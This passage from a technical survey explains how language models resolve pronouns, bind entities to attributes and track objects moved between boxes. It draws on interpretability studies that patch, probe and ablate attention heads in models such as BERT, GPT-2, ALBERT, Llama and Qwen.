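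This head reads from the same position as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, but its output directly lowers the logit of "John". At least some of its effect may therefore bypass the queries of later heads. A model can suppress a name by directing its copying heads elsewhere or by cancelling what they write, but only the first is routing. The trained 160M model still chose the right name 78 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced this head's output with an average, so it doesn't depend entirely on this head.

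## Linking pronouns to the things they refer to

A name mover can work by repeating a word already in the text, but pronouns are harder to explain this way. In "Mary left early because she was tired", "Mary" and "she" are coreferent, meaning they refer to the same person, and "Mary" is the antecedent of "she". A head that copied the antecedent would produce "Mary" again. To produce "she", the model needs only a few facts about Mary, such as gender and number, but some part of it has to turn those facts into a pronoun.

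### A head that finds antecedents

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 heads of BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. They used CoNLL-2012, a collection of documents with coreferent expressions marked, and cut each document to 128 tokens. For every expression with an antecedent, they took the word that its main word attended to most, and checked whether that was the main word of an antecedent. They compared BERT's best head with three simple methods:

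| Accuracy (%) | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other expression | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Hand-written rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT's best head, in layer 5 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rules check first for an identical phrase, then for the same main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person. If all three checks fail, they choose the nearest expression. The BERT attention head did nearly as well as the rules, although nobody had trained it on coreference.

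The test considers only which word gets the most attention, ignoring the separator markers that often absorb much of a head's attention. A head could therefore score well while giving the antecedent little weight. Picking the best of many heads also inflates the score. Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020) ran the same test on an untrained network in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, and its best head scored 50 per cent. This is close to the score for matching identical words, perhaps because identical words start with identical embeddings and some random heads happen to match them.

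They also trained models with a penalty that pushed heads towards fixed patterns, such as always attending to the next token. The best head scored 28 per cent when half the heads were guided this way, and 21 per cent when all were. An ordinary model had a head that scored 68 per cent, yet both guided models were better at predicting hidden words, so good prediction evidently doesn't require a head that does well on this test. The guided models may still have linked pronouns to antecedents in several steps, through the tokens in between. The half-guided model also had a head that scored 84 per cent on short artificial sentences, such as one about a CEO and "her company".

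### Turning attention to the antecedent up and down

Researchers can use translation to test what this attention does. The English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the German noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) had two translation models choose between versions of a sentence that differed only in the pronoun. The researchers then changed how much attention one head gave to the antecedent.

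To give the antecedent a weight of C, they set its score to

s = ln(C S / (1 − C))

where S is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the other tokens. A weight of 0.99 requires e^s to be 99 times S, and a weight of 0.01 requires it to be S/99. The other tokens keep their scores, so they share the remaining attention in the same proportions as before.

The smaller model, OPUS-MT, normally chose the right pronoun about 80 per cent of the time. Setting the weight to 0.01 for its most influential head lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and setting it to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5. This head is in the half of the model that writes the German text, and it reads the position one token before the antecedent, where the model was about to write that noun. The stream there can already contain the model's prediction of the noun, so a head can get information about a word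 without reading that word's position.

Other heads attended to the antecedent but had no measurable effect on the choice of pronoun. In the larger model, NLLB-200, several heads linked English pronouns to their English antecedents during translation into French, but accuracy didn't measurably change when Mąka and colleagues altered these heads' attention. Accuracy was already about 92 per cent, so it had little room to rise, but it could have fallen substantially. These heads may serve some other purpose, or other heads may be able to replace them.

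One NLLB-200 head attended little to the German antecedent, but forcing it to attend more raised accuracy by 3 points. Its OV circuit could evidently pass on useful information from the antecedent, but its QK circuit rarely selected that word. The researchers then trained individual OPUS-MT heads to attend more strongly to antecedents, which raised accuracy by up to 5 points without making translations worse. Part of the problem was therefore selecting the right word, as with GPT-2 Small's trouble with long lists. These experiments don't show what information the heads pass on, though, and the noun's gender alone would be enough to choose the right pronoun.

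### From a name to a pronoun

In GPT-2 Small, MLP layers seem to play a large part in inferring gender from a name. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents an algorithm that tests a model's connections by removing them one at a time, restoring those whose removal changes the output. Mathwin and colleagues applied it to sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he".

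This circuit relies more on MLP layers than the indirect-object circuit does. Layers 3 and 5 are important at "Dave", where the model has to work out the gender. Two heads then move information from "Dave" to "is", the MLP in layer 7 processes it there, and two later heads carry the result from "is" to the end of the sentence. The last two heads don't need to attend to "Dave", so a test like the one on BERT would not detect their role in linking the pronoun to its antecedent. Their behaviour fits the routing account, but they move the result of this processing rather than the name itself.

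When the right pronoun is already in the text, heads can copy it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts that, for example, introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then require a pronoun for the technician. Adding the sentence about the customer cut Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 90.4 to 48.8 per cent.

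The researchers looked for heads that retrieve the pronoun that goes with the technician, and separately for heads that repeat the most recent pronoun. In the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, zeroing 11 heads of the first kind reduced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16 on 50 test examples, while zeroing 11 random heads reduced it by only 0.07. An accuracy of 0.16 is worse than guessing among the three pronouns, as one would expect if the model now tended to use the customer's pronoun. But in Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the chosen heads had no more effect than zeroing random ones.

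Many heads, each with a small effect, usually contributed to repeating the latest pronoun. In a Qwen model, zeroing one of these heads raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which Trinley and colleagues take as a sign that the two routes compete. Both routes copy a pronoun, so a model can copy well and still wrongly refer to the technician as "she".

### When the grammar doesn't settle it

Sometimes a pronoun's gender and number fit two candidates. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but changing "successful" to "available" makes it refer to George. For *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) collected 200 such sentence pairs. They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two candidates in its place.

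Their main model was the largest version of ALBERT, which processes text in both directions and uses the same 64 heads in each of its 12 layers. It got both sentences right in 31.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 94.1 per cent for people. The researchers traced information only in pairs that the model got right. They swapped one internal vector at a time between the two sentences, testing each head's queries, keys, values and output separately. Twenty-three of the 64 heads had a significant effect in at least one layer and position.

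Some heads moved information about the cue, "successful" or "available", to neutral tokens such as a comma, and other heads then moved it to "Paul" and "George". In the last layer, a head at the hidden pronoun attended to one of the two names, and swapping that head's keys at the names changed the answer. The keys carried information that earlier heads had moved to the names, which is K-composition, as in induction.

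The results didn't fit this order exactly. Swaps at the hidden pronoun had an effect from layer 6, but swaps at the names had none until layer 9, so some of the cue seems to have reached the pronoun by a shorter path. As a control, Yamakoshi and colleagues made one candidate plural and hid the cue, so that only "was" or "were" indicated which candidate the pronoun referred to. Information then moved more directly from the verb to the pronoun. Swaps between sentences with synonymous cues had no significant effect. The largest RoBERTa model gave similar results, but smaller models didn't.

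The last step in ALBERT looks like routing, since one head selects a name and the model then predicts that name. But the sentence doesn't state that the caller is the one who might be unsuccessful, so the model has to infer it by combining "tried to call" with "successful". The swaps show where the cue goes in the model, but not which components make this inference.

### How a model gets to "them"

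Plural pronouns are an even harder case for copying, because "them" can refer to two people the text mentions one at a time. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". The model can continue with "them", or with "her" for one of the women. If "sister" is replaced with "bike", "them" makes little sense.

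Models also preferred "them" less when "with" joined the two nouns. A regression on about 350 prompts gives these differences between the probability of the plural pronoun and that of the singular one:

| Phrase | Plural minus singular |
|---|---|
| Mary and David | +0.33 |
| Mary and her brother | +0.13 |
| Mary with David | −0.34 |
| Mary and her bike | −0.53 |

The researchers worked mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 28 layers, and found similar attention patterns in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 Medium. They took "sister" sentences that the model continued with "them" and patched in activations from the matching "bike" sentences. Among the attention layers, only layer 23 directly affected the probability of "them". The researchers call the two heads in that layer with the largest effects pronoun-selection heads.

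At the final "at", these heads attended to both "Mary" and "sister", and one clearly attended more to "sister". In the "bike" sentences, that head attended to "Mary". The more a head attended to the second noun over the first, the more the model favoured the plural pronoun, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two heads. Because these correlations pool both kinds of sentence, they may mostly reflect the difference between the "sister" and "bike" sentences.

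Dang and colleagues then patched the selection heads' inputs separately. Replacing the keys and values at the second noun made "them" much less likely, while replacing the queries at "at" didn't affect the prediction. This differs from the indirect-object circuit, where the query redirects the name movers. Here the second noun follows "Mary and her", so its position can already hold information about the pair.

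Copying information from two singular nouns is not always enough to produce a plural pronoun. Suppose the vectors at "Mary" and "sister" contain nothing about each other, and that reading either one alone would change the logit difference between "them" and "her" by −2 or −1 respectively. Because a head averages over positions, its direct effect when it reads both must lie between these values, which still favours "her". For the model to prefer "them", it must add the information that there are two people, either in a vector that the head reads or in a later component that detects two people in the head's output.

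Dang and colleagues traced the paths into the selection heads' values at the second noun. Heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 affected these values, and head 9 in layer 17 had the strongest effect. This head attends from the final "at" to the whole of "Mary and her sister". In "Mary and her bike" its attention stops at "her", and when "with" joins the nouns it hardly attends to the second one. The researchers call it a plurality-formation head and suggest that it represents the pair and passes that representation to the selection heads.

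However, the attention pattern is inconsistent with the path. What the head writes at "at" can't change a value vector at "sister", because "sister" comes before "at". It could affect the selection heads' queries at "at", but patching those queries had no effect. The head's effect on the values at "sister" must therefore come from what it writes at "sister".

The patch also replaced a person with an object, so "them" may have dropped because the heads no longer detected a second person, rather than because they lost a signal for "pair". Sentences that use "with" offer a cleaner comparison because the nouns stay the same. The researchers patched from those too, but across their experiments they found considerable effects only at the final token and at the word they had changed. This suggests that the noun after "with" carries little information about how the pair is joined.

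The path-patching results therefore support routing in the last step, where information that the selection heads read from the antecedents affects the pronoun. They don't show that earlier heads build the plural by copying. The researchers compare the selection heads to name movers but report no copy scores, so we don't know whether these heads pass on the nouns, a plural feature or something closer to "them".

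They also found a head in layer 13 that resembles the one in BERT. It attends from "he" to "John", from "her" to "Mary", and from a later "them" to the whole phrase. It accounted for about a quarter of the probability difference, although it may not directly help predict the pronoun. Patching a late MLP layer also had a strong effect. That layer could map the two people to one plural pronoun, but its function in the circuit is still unknown.

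## Retrieving what is bound to an entity

After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model should answer "Ann". A name mover could copy either name, and the model can't choose between them by ruling out a repeated name, because neither is repeated. An induction head wouldn't help either, because at the second "pie" it would find the first one and copy the full stop after it. The model needs a record that "Ann" goes with "pie" and "Pete" with "jam". Researchers call this the binding problem, and it arises whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind. The pairs are new in each text, so the record has to be in the model's activations, not its weights.

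### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that models attach the same internal tag, called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. They worked mainly with a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob lives in Thailand's. On their account, the streams at "Alice" and "France" share one tag, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. To say which city Bob lives in, the model finds the country with Bob's tag.

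If this is right, the position at "France" should hold the country and its tag but nothing about Alice. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations there, at every layer, with those for the first country in a text about other people, and kept the other activations fixed. The model then answered as if Alice lived in the new country. If the position had stored the resident's name, the swap would have brought in the wrong person and broken the link to Alice.

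The tags should also work regardless of where the words appear. Rotary encoding adds position separately in each layer, so researchers can make an activation appear to be elsewhere in the text without changing the activation. Moving "Alice" and "Bob" past each other in this way barely changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, which favoured the later country regardless of which person the question was about.

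Feng and Steinhardt then changed the tags alone. If a tag is a vector added to the word's own vector, subtracting the average activation at the first country from the average at the second should cancel out the words and leave the difference between the tags. They estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should exchange the two tags. They did the same for the people. The table gives accuracy judged against the original text, corrected for any general preference for one country:

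| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model pair each person with the wrong country, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

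Tags from one task also worked in others. In a version with three people, accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags and 0.30 with none. Tags from sentences about favourite foods gave 0.80, and tags from sentences about coloured shapes gave 0.71. A pointer should be independent of its content in this way. But the tags are less distinct than computer addresses. Mixtures of tags also functioned as tags, and when two tags were too similar, the model did no better than guessing between the pairs.

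Some tasks don't use binding IDs. When a model had to link the letters in a multiple-choice list to the options "Positive" and "Negative", replacing the activations at the end of one option changed the letter almost every time. The replaced tokens were the same in both texts, so their activations must have held the letter itself. Even when binding IDs do lead the model to "Thailand", some component still has to turn the country into its capital, "Bangkok", and these experiments don't show which one.

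*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified part of what the tags contain. A small subspace of the activations encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and editing activations in this subspace changes which attribute the model pairs with which entity. This is compatible with the result on moving words, because that experiment changed the apparent position of "Alice" but not any label such as "first person".

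### Finding the right box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the heads that use this kind of information. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the question, so the model can't answer by finding a matching phrase and continuing it. LLaMA-7B got 66 per cent right, compared with 14 per cent for guessing among the objects.

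Working back from the output with path patching, the researchers found 72 heads in four groups:

| Group | Heads | Acts at | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The first "F" | Something about that box's clause |
| Position detectors | 20 | The "F" in the question | The object's place in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The final "the" | The object's place in the list |
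| Value fetchers | 40 | The final "the" | The object |

The detectors read the structure readers' output, and the transmitters read the detectors' output, so both steps are V-composition. The last step is Q-composition, because the transmitters' output becomes part of the value fetchers' queries. This makes the value fetchers attend to the position of "apple" and read the object there. The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers in much the same way.

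To find out what each group passes on, the researchers patched its heads from one text into another. For example, the original text puts a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z, in that order, and asks what Box X contains. The patch comes from a text whose right answer is "computer", the third object in that text. The patched model should answer "computer" if the heads pass on the object, or "cross" if they pass on its place in the list. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried the place. The structure readers did not carry the object, its place or the letter of the box, and their contribution is still unexplained.

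The transmitters seem to count pairs of objects and boxes rather than tokens, and to be sensitive to how the text relates each object to its box. When the patch came from a text with extra words at the start, at the end or between object and box, the model named the object in the corresponding place in the list 34 to 38 per cent of the time. This fell to 25 per cent with an extra object-and-box clause at the start, 20 per cent with an earlier mention of three more boxes, and 18 per cent when the text described the object as "not in" the box. Even the highest of these figures is low, so place in the list can be only part of what directs the value fetchers.

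The 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy when all other heads were held at their average outputs. The circuit is still incomplete, because removing the value fetchers reduced its accuracy to zero, while the full model kept 19 per cent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked the value fetchers on 500 examples. They measured whether each head attended most to the right object, whether its output favoured a wrong one, and whether replacing it made the right answer more likely. Some heads didn't behave as value fetchers should, so their labels are doubtful. But exchanging QK or OV matrices between heads in the same group tended to disturb the model less than exchanging them across groups, which gives the grouping some support.

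Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82 per cent of the box questions correctly, using mostly the same heads as the original and some additional ones. When Prakash and colleagues patched the value fetchers' outputs from these models into the original, its accuracy rose to the same level. The gain could come from better selection of the object or a clearer representation of it. Patching the transmitters' outputs also helped substantially, and these heads mainly carry information about position, so better selection must account for at least part of the gain.

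### Addresses, pointers and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, described a more general pattern, which they call a lookback:

1. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "second character", to two later positions.
2. One copy, the address, sits in the residual stream beside the content that the model may need, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position that will need it.
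3. The pointer forms a query and the address forms a key. They match, so a head attends to the address, and its OV circuit brings the payload forward.

An induction head works slightly differently because its query comes from the current token itself, whereas in a lookback both the pointer and the address are copies of information from elsewhere.

The researchers tested this mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories such as one in which Bob fills a container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee. They then asked the model what Carla believes her container holds. According to the researchers, the model answers with two lookbacks. The stream at "coffee" includes the tags "second character" and "second object", which match the pointers built from the question. The payload of this first lookback is another tag, "second drink", which serves as the pointer for a second lookback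 that retrieves the word "coffee".

A patch at the final token separates the two steps. The patch comes from a second story, which reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so that the right answer is "tea", the first drink in that story. Patching the residual stream after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then it had already retrieved the word. Patching anywhere from layer 34 to layer 52 made it answer "beer". Beer is the wrong answer for both stories and doesn't appear in the second one, so the patch must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

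Another experiment shows that the pointer and address have to match. Some stories state whether one character can observe the other. The researchers took activations from a story where the character can observe the other and patched them into a story where he can't. Between layers 24 and 31, patching only the sentence about observing or only the question and answer had no effect, but patching both made the model answer as though the character had seen what happened.

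Models also seem to reread bindings when a question requires them. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave two entities different colours and tried to decode the colours at one entity's token. That entity's own colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other's, and the advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. Some bindings that researchers can decode are also less useful to the model than others. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that the stream at one token can encode both the current entity and the previous one, in largely separate directions, but the models it examined made only limited use of the information about the previous entity.

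### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

With two characters or three countries, every item is at or near one end of the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or three related words, and found that the order of the groups explains much less in the middle. They distinguish three kinds of information that could lead the model to the answer:

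- Positional retrieval uses the group's place in the list.
- Lexical retrieval uses the word in the question, such as "Tim", to find whatever is bound to it.
- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer, which originally came from the answer's own position.

Normally all three lead to the same word. To separate them, the researchers paired texts like these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
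- Counterfactual: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers took the stream at the last token of the counterfactual text, from the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original. Each kind of retrieval then predicts a different answer:

| What the model uses from the patch | Value in the counterfactual text | Answer in the original text |
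|---|---|---|
| Position | Second group | jam |
| The word in the question | Ann | ale |
| The pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| None of these | – | tea |

Reflexive retrieval is useful because heads can only read from earlier positions. If the question is "Who loves tea?", lexical retrieval would need the residual stream at "Tim" to include "tea", which comes later. With reflexive retrieval, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, heads there fetch the pointer from the first "tea", and other heads carry it to the last token, where it directs attention back to "Tim". This seems roundabout, because the model must in some sense already represent the answer before it can point to it.

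Blocking attention in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, supported this route. When the answer came first in its group, the researchers stopped the question word from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6 per cent. When the answer came later in the group, accuracy was still 90 per cent after they blocked the question word's attention to all the listed words in every layer. Lexical retrieval should still work under that block because it needs only the question word itself.

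If a patched model answers "pie", the patch might have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", which appears nowhere in the original text. The patched model didn't answer "cod", as expected if the patch contained a pointer with nothing to point to. It did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, after retrieval had begun, so the first result wasn't due to a general block on words missing from the text.

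Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on all nine models and the full set of ten on two models. They found a consistent pattern. With 20 groups, position largely determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. There, the models relied mainly on reflexive retrieval when the answer came first in its group, on lexical retrieval when it came last, and on both when it came in between.

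The 20 per cent figure understates the influence of position for two reasons. It counts only answers from the exact group the patch indicated, but many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The patches also make the three signals point to different answers. When the researchers made position point to the same answer as whichever of the other two signals mattered more, the model consistently gave that answer.

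### A pointer made of several signals

To describe how the signals combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_lex [i = l] + w_ref [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, and each w is a learned weight. The square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of a single group. The positional signal is a bell curve, N, centred on group p. Its width, σ_p, is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

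Suppose, using invented weights, that the positional signal indicates group 10 of 20, with a peak of 3 and a standard deviation of two groups. Alone, it gives group 10 a probability of only 25 per cent and each neighbour 18 per cent. A lexical signal of 3 alone would give its group 51 per cent. If both signals indicate group 10, its probability rises to 87 per cent, so together they usually select the right group even though neither is reliable by itself.

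The researchers fitted this formula to Gemma 2B's behaviour on a task about musicians, genres and instruments. They ran 150 patches for each combination of p, l and r, and averaged the resulting probabilities. The table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched these averages on combinations held out from fitting. The measure is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 means the distributions are identical.

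| Version | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All three, with position exact instead of blurred | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

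The full formula averages 95 per cent agreement, which measures how closely it predicts the average distribution, not how many individual answers it gets right. Exact position alone does worse than treating all the groups as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group when the model often chooses another. Still, removing position from the full formula lowers agreement to about 67 per cent. Results were similar on a second task and in a Qwen model.

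An attention head can use several signals at once because matches on separate features, such as order and a particular word, add up in its score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* shows this in a small trained head that finds its target by matching two independent features. Swapping both features between the keys at two positions moved all the attention from one position to the other. The paper's method also found low-dimensional binding features in the queries and keys of Llama and Qwen models.

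Retrieval is therefore still pointer-like, since the patched signals direct the model to a place in the text and don't produce an answer if their target is missing. But the pointer combines several partial descriptions of the target, whereas a pointer in a computer program holds a single exact address. The positional description can lead to a neighbouring group. This doesn't show that a head blends the contents of neighbouring groups, because the patches replaced the whole stream at the last token and the probabilities are averages over many texts. A head that attends sharply to one group in each text, but sometimes to the wrong one, could produce the same blurred average.

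When the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the results still depended mainly on the number of groups, so softmax spreading attention over a longer text doesn't fully explain the blur. A simple classifier could identify the first and last groups from the model's activations, but the activations for the middle groups overlapped, and they overlapped more in longer lists. The tags for order therefore seem to become too similar, and Feng and Steinhardt also found that models confuse pairs when their tags are too similar. Merullo and colleagues found a similar limit in GPT-2 Small.

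The balance between the signals can also change. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studies how a model's method of encoding position affects retrieval. It measures the balance as the rate of positional answers divided by the combined rate of lexical and reflexive ones. In Gemma 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the balance by inserting filler sentences between the groups. The pattern stayed much the same when the text was ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied more on position, although positional information was also becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that this combination may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

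## Tracking entities when their state changes

Suppose a text puts a peach in Box 1 and a jar in Box 2, then continues "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." A model could track the contents of every box and update them after each sentence, or it could work out a box's contents only when asked about it. The second method fits the routing account better, because heads at the end of the text could do most of the computation by reading from the right earlier positions.

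*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that a model can answer questions about an untouched box by copying from the initial description. A fair test therefore has to ask about boxes whose contents have changed.

Even small models can follow some changes. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short stories in which people carry objects from place to place. Human readers, given a choice of places, picked the object's final location 79.3 per cent of the time. On a comparable test, the accuracy of Pythia models rose from 53.5 per cent with 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent with 12 billion, and two models with about 70 billion were nearly perfect. These scores don't show how the models track the objects.

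### Looking for a stored picture

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave early evidence that language models store a representation of the situation a text describes. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, on two older models, BART and T5. Using the activations at the words that first described a beaker, the probes identified its contents after a series of pourings about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for assuming that nothing had changed. Drożdż and Heilbron note that, according to later work, most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases.

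The encoders in BART and T5 attend to the whole input, so the vectors at a beaker's description can change in response to later sentences. In Llama and GPT models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so any updated representation of the beaker's state would have to be at a later position.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for one there. Their texts described seven boxes, added up to 12 operations and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the final "the". These are the results for CodeLlama-13B, counting only objects that the text mentions:

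| What the probes predict | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven boxes holds an object, if any | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Whether an object is in the box in question | About 0.9 | About 0.5 |

The first task is harder, as its chance level shows, but the probes still recovered little of the full state of the boxes. The 0.9 also overstates how well the probes did on the box in question, because most objects aren't in it. These probes found 63 per cent of the objects that were in the box, and only 57 per cent of the objects they predicted to be there were. Probes that looked for a box's current contents at the end of each operation did much worse, at 29 and 13 per cent respectively.

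A probe that reads one position could miss information that the model spreads over several. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at the end of every sentence in a story. A linear probe on single sentences identified an object's location correctly 42.0 per cent of the time. Liu then built a decoder that predicted where each person was and who held each object, and applied the rule that an object moves with whoever holds it. The decoder reached only 46.2 per cent when it treated each sentence separately. When it also learned how these facts persist or change from one sentence to the next, it reached 98.1 per cent, or 97.3 per cent using only the story so far. The activations evidently record each event well, but the decoder did the updating itself, so its success doesn't show that the model keeps track of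 the current state.

A model could also update the contents of one box layer by layer once it reaches the question. The box's earlier contents should then be easiest to decode in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such order in CodeLlama or Llama-3.1-70B. Both models seemed to gather the relevant sentences in parallel.

Transformers can learn to combine changes across layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the order of three or five objects after a series of shuffles. The models' activations fitted a method called an associative scan, though some models first computed whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even. In the scan, one layer combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, and each later layer combines neighbouring results from the layer before, so eight shuffles need about three layers and 100 need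 about seven. Combining two shuffles can produce one that isn't in the input, so a head that only copies can't do it.

Li and colleagues left open whether models use this method for ordinary language. Tang and colleagues suspect that box stories don't encourage models to use it, because each operation names the object it affects and the answer is always a word in the text.

### Adding an object

When a later sentence adds an object to a box, CodeLlama reuses much of the retrieval mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found for boxes that don't change. Tang and colleagues traced one circuit for objects in the initial description and another for added objects. The circuits share many of the heads that find the object's place and retrieve the object. They share few of the heads that link an object to its box, but the earliest group of these does much the same job in both circuits. When they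 put one circuit's earliest group into the other, the receiving circuit still worked fairly well. Both circuits also pass on the object's place in interchangeable parts of the residual stream.

This mechanism is better at finding one object than at listing all of them. When a box held both original and added objects, the first object CodeLlama named was right 91 per cent of the time, but its full list was right only 19 per cent of the time. It usually listed either the original objects or the added ones, rarely both.

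### Removing an object

Removal is harder to explain by retrieval, because "Remove the jar from Box 2" mentions the object that the model should leave out. Tang and colleagues compared CodeLlama's logits with and without such a sentence. The sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but it raised the jar's much less, so the jar fell in the ranking. The jar also fell, though not as far, when the question was about a different box.

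The team then trained probes to tell whether an object was in a given box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. In the removal sentence, the signal for "removed" was present at both "jar" and "2", but was clearer at "2". To see which signal the model uses, they erased each one by deleting the directions that the probes relied on. Erasing it at "jar", in an early layer, made the model list the jar again. Erasing it at "2" had no effect, so the model uses the signal at "jar" even though the one at "2" is clearer.

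It seems to tag the jar as removed, without tying the tag to Box 2. At "jar", it hasn't yet read which box the sentence is about. In the standard test, this global tag causes no trouble, because no object is in two boxes at once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in three other situations:

- The text says to remove the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. The model should still list the hat in Box 3.
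- Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. The model should still list the pill in Box 3.
- The text removes the peach from Box 1 and later puts it in Box 0. The model should list it in Box 0.

They wrote 300 examples of each and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out. They then tried to repair these errors by erasing the tag at the object's name in the removal sentence. The table gives the results in per cent:

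| Situation | Errors, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired | Errors, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| Same object in two boxes | 56 | 73 | 27 | 74 |
| Object removed, then put back | 62 | 24 | 1 | 50 |

The case with two pills is the best evidence because it has a clear right answer. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it may name the wrong box, so leaving the hat out is reasonable. The repair rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report whichever layer worked best, and the last rate is based on only a handful of errors.

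Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama least when the object had been put back. To answer correctly in that case, the model also has to track the order of the two operations, and erasing the tag doesn't help with that. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this error, so it must have some way for a later addition to override the tag.

The tag can't work by copying alone. A copying head that attended to "jar" in the removal sentence would make "jar" more likely, when it should become less likely. Skipping that sentence isn't enough, because heads could still copy "jar" from the initial description. That position can't contain the tag because it comes before the removal. Some component after the removal sentence must use the tag, either by routing attention away from the first "jar" or by lowering the logit of "jar" directly.

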